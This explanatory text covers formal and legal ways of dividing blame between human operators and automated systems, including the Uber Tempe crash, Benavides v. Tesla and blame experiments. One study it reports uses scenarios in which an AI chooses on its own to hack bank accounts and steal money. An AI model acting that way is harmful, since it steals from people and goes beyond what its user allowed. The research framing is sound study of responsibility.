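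A degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while all ten have a blame of 1/10.

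Suppose only one high-pressure alarm in ten on the column is followed by real danger, because the policy corrects the pressure in the other nine cases. An operator who believes these odds and ignores an alarm has a degree of blame of about 0.1. If a separate gauge in plain view shows 4 bar and rising, the degree of blame should be close to 1 even if the operator never looked at the gauge. Chockler and Halpern note that what a person should have known may matter more in law than what they did know.

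As Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, neither number measures moral responsibility, because both leave out the person's intentions and alternatives. A one-in-ten chance of burning somebody is a good reason to glance at a gauge, but the figure of 0.1 doesn't reflect how little effort the glance would have taken.

### When each action changes the next

These tests work best on a single decision. On the column, the policy acts every minute and responds to what the operator has done, so changing one past action would also have changed later ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) show in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* how this makes the usual tests give wrong answers.

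In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and does nothing at the next opportunity because the water is already poisoned. If the assassin had held back the first time, they would have poisoned it the second time. Saving the victim therefore requires changing both decisions, so under the but-for test, the two decisions together are the cause of death, even though the second was to do nothing. The same thing happens if the column's policy opens the steam valve too far at 02:00 and leaves it there at 02:01.

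A test by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoids this by allowing the investigator to hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. With the assassin's later inaction held fixed, the first poisoning alone is the cause. But the test fails in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the investigator holds fixed that the wine was poisoned, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the test counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. In fact, the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

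An investigator who changes the operator's action in a simulator has to let the policy respond to the change, rather than replay the valve positions from the log.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that handles both examples. The investigator finds the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome, then checks what each party knew when it acted. If the party would have had the same information in the altered history, its action is part of the cause. If its information would have been different, the action is only a condition the investigator has to hold fixed. Under this definition, the first poisoning is a cause, the later inaction is a condition, and the bodyguard is cleared.

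Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the scoring by leaving a party's own conditions out of the count. Under a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula, the assassin who would have tried again scores 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes, while one who would have tried only once scores 1. With the correction, both score 1. Without it, a policy that would have repeated its mistake every minute would look less responsible than one that would have made it once.

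To see how much these corrections matter, they simulated a card game in which a pair of players with fixed strategies bid against two opponents. They played 50 games at each of five sizes and looked for changes that would have made the pair win the games it didn't. Even a five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of a cause and the conditions for it. In most games where the pair made 12 plays in total, the but-for test wrongly counted at least three plays as causes, and the Halpern-Pearl test wrongly counted at least two.

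Correcting such errors changed the two players' responsibility scores by a combined 50 to 112 per cent in the most affected games, depending on the scoring method. Some corrections had little effect. For example, removing the bodyguard type of error changed the scores from Chockler and Halpern's method in only one of the 250 games.

All such results depend on the investigator's model. Where chance plays a part, several models can fit the same records but differ in what they predict would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose one family of models and assumed that the players' strategies and every chance event were known. A plant investigator rarely has that much information. Suppose a competent operator would have pressed the column's button after 24 minutes. That would have kept the relief valve shut in a simulator where the plant needs 5 minutes to respond, but not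 in one where it needs 7. If the records fit both simulators, the investigator should report both results.

### Dividing blame for a poor record

Sometimes the question is who was responsible for a year of bad results rather than a single accident. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic studied this in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021). Suppose poor decisions by the policy and the operator cost the column's deployer 10,000 euros a year. Replacing only the policy's decisions with ideal ones would save 6,000, replacing only the operator's would save 2,000, and replacing both would save the full 10,000.

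The simplest method assigns each party blame for what it could save by improving alone, which is 6,000 for the policy and 2,000 for the operator. This leaves the other 2,000 unassigned, because it can be saved only if both improve. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each party saves when it improves first and when it improves second. The policy's share is $(6{,}000 + 8{,}000)/2 = 7{,}000$ and the operator's is $(2{,}000 + 4{,}000)/2 = 3{,}000$.

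The Shapley value divides the whole loss among the parties, but the 2021 paper shows that it can assign a party more blame after that party's performance improves, so it would be a poor basis for an operator's bonus. The paper also sets out a principle that suits any investigation: nobody should receive more blame merely because the investigator lacks information about how the parties behave. If the column's log doesn't show whether the alarm sounded, the investigator could calculate the operator's blame for both cases and use the lower result. In the paper's simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less reliable when information was missing.

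### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board describes machine learning as part of how companies develop such systems, but the decisions that mattered most in this crash followed rules written by engineers, and the report doesn't describe a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

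| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
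| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid braking violently on false alarms, and the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software was not designed to use it just to reduce the impact.

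The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, so some attentive drivers might have failed to stop completely, although braking late would still have slowed the car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone had been streaming a video throughout.

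The operator's inattention was probably a but-for cause of the crash, but so were several of Uber's decisions. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with the test equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and in a track test by Thatcham Research, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on, so keeping it on had been technically possible.

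About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no company-wide safety plan. Uber could easily have foreseen the danger, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported that they sometimes met people crossing outside crosswalks.

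The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes. The board called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation and said people are very poor at monitoring automated systems. Uber should therefore have expected some operators to stop watching, which increases the company's responsibility but does not remove the operator's.

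The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. In March 2019, a county attorney brought in to avoid a conflict of interest found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

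The defence said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her own phone had distracted her. The cabin camera showed the direction of her eyes, but the two accounts differ over which phone she was looking at. If the defence was right, the distraction came partly from her employer.

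Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She was the only person convicted, although the NTSB found serious failures by people above her. But she probably had the time and the means to prevent the crash, unlike the column's operator on the night the level sensor stuck.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury reached a more divided result in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise constantly. Autopilot used trained neural networks to recognise the road, but the reported case did not depend on reinforcement learning.

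The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. If the remaining $43 million is a 33 per cent share, the total compensation was about $130 million. Punitive damages punish the company's own conduct and don't depend on its percentage of responsibility, so a party that is a third responsible can owe far more than a third of the compensation.

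A jury's percentages also mean something different from Chockler and Halpern's scores. If a watchful driver would have stopped, and so would a better-designed car, each party scores 1. The jury's figures had to add up to 100, so it had to compare how badly each party had behaved.

That comparison included what Tesla had led drivers to believe. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, explains that the court let the jury consider Tesla's marketing of Autopilot alongside evidence about the system's design and warnings. Together, these could show that the company had consciously disregarded known risks. No one disputed that the driver was also negligent. A designer who tells customers that a policy needs little supervision may therefore share responsibility when those customers supervise it badly. The same could apply to a supplier whose executive says that the operator doesn't need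 to do anything.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence more than supported it, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that a company shouldn't pay punitive damages for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief against the verdict that month, lists the appeal as pending.

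### A wrong answer from a remote operator

Robotaxi companies employ remote operators who help a car from a distance, often by answering queries from its software instead of steering. Investigators need to reconstruct these operators' part in an accident slightly differently. Suppose a car stops at roadworks and sends a request to pass through the oncoming lane. The operator wrongly approves it, and the car hits a van.

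If the car would have kept waiting until the operator answered, the operator's reply is a but-for cause of the accident. If the software would have gone ahead after ten seconds without an answer, the reply probably isn't, and the investigator should look at the rule that allowed this. If the car's own sensors could detect the van, the car should not have carried out the manoeuvre under German law.

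To judge the operator's blame, the investigator needs the picture that reached the operator's screen, the length of any delay, and the exact wording of the question the operator was asked. Approval was reasonable if the operator saw a frozen image of an empty lane, but not if the operator could see the van. The investigator could not tell these cases apart from a log that recorded only "operator approved".

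### How people divide blame between a person and an AI

Psychologists have started to study how people judge accidents involving both a person and an AI. These judgments differ from the results of the formal tests in ways that matter to an operator, because jurors and managers don't calculate $1/(N+1)$ when they assign responsibility.

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, describes an experiment in which 50 participants watched 16 simulated commutes that all ended late. In each commute, a person and an AI shared the driving. The person knew about road closures, the AI knew about congestion, and neither knew about accidents. Once in each journey, the person decided who would drive the rest of the way. Participants then rated the person's and the AI's responsibility from 0 to 100.

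The commutes came in pairs with identical routes and decisions. In one commute of each pair, the opposite decision would have got the car there on time, and in the other it would have made no difference. This should matter a great deal under the but-for test, but on average participants rated the person only 6.5 points higher when the opposite decision would have worked. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so there may have been no effect.

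Participants held the person more responsible than the AI overall. Their ratings of the person rose when the decision had been a bad one given what the person knew, which is closer to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. Ratings of the AI closely followed how long it had driven. The full model, which combined what would have happened with how expected the other decision was, best predicted the average ratings of the person. But it was the best fit for only 3 of the 50 participants, while a model based only on how long the person drove was the best fit for 21, so jurors who hear the same evidence may judge responsibility by different criteria.

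People judged the AI more harshly in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Over five studies, participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss. The story involves a deliberate crime by a general-purpose AI, so it differs considerably from a case involving a control policy.

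| What the human user did | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 |
| Told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| Gave no such goal, and the AI chose both goal and method | 48 | 78 |

Participants gave higher causal ratings to whoever chose the harmful method. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, participants rated the person 92 and the AI about 25. They therefore judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same choice.

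Ratings also depended on who else appeared in the story. Adding the AI's developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. Participants judged the developer about as severely for skipping safety tests as for ignoring their results. In the version where the AI chose to hack, splitting the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out the model's instructions cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing.

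Readers may therefore blame the operator more when an accident report mentions only "the operator" and "the system" than when it also names the designer, the process engineer and the manager who set the roster. Naming more parties could also lead readers to blame a careless operator too little. The evidence for this effect comes from short stories read online, and the effect may be weaker in a trial that lasts weeks.

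Previous research doesn't settle whether people tend to blame the person or the machine. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed humans less than self-driving systems, while Tsirtsis and colleagues cite one in which drivers received more blame than their automated cars when both made mistakes. Neither new experiment tested someone who failed to stop a machine after hours of watching it work, which is the column operator's usual position. For that case, an investigator would do better to show a jury or a manager the timeline, what the operator's screen displayed and the simulated alternatives than a single responsibility score.
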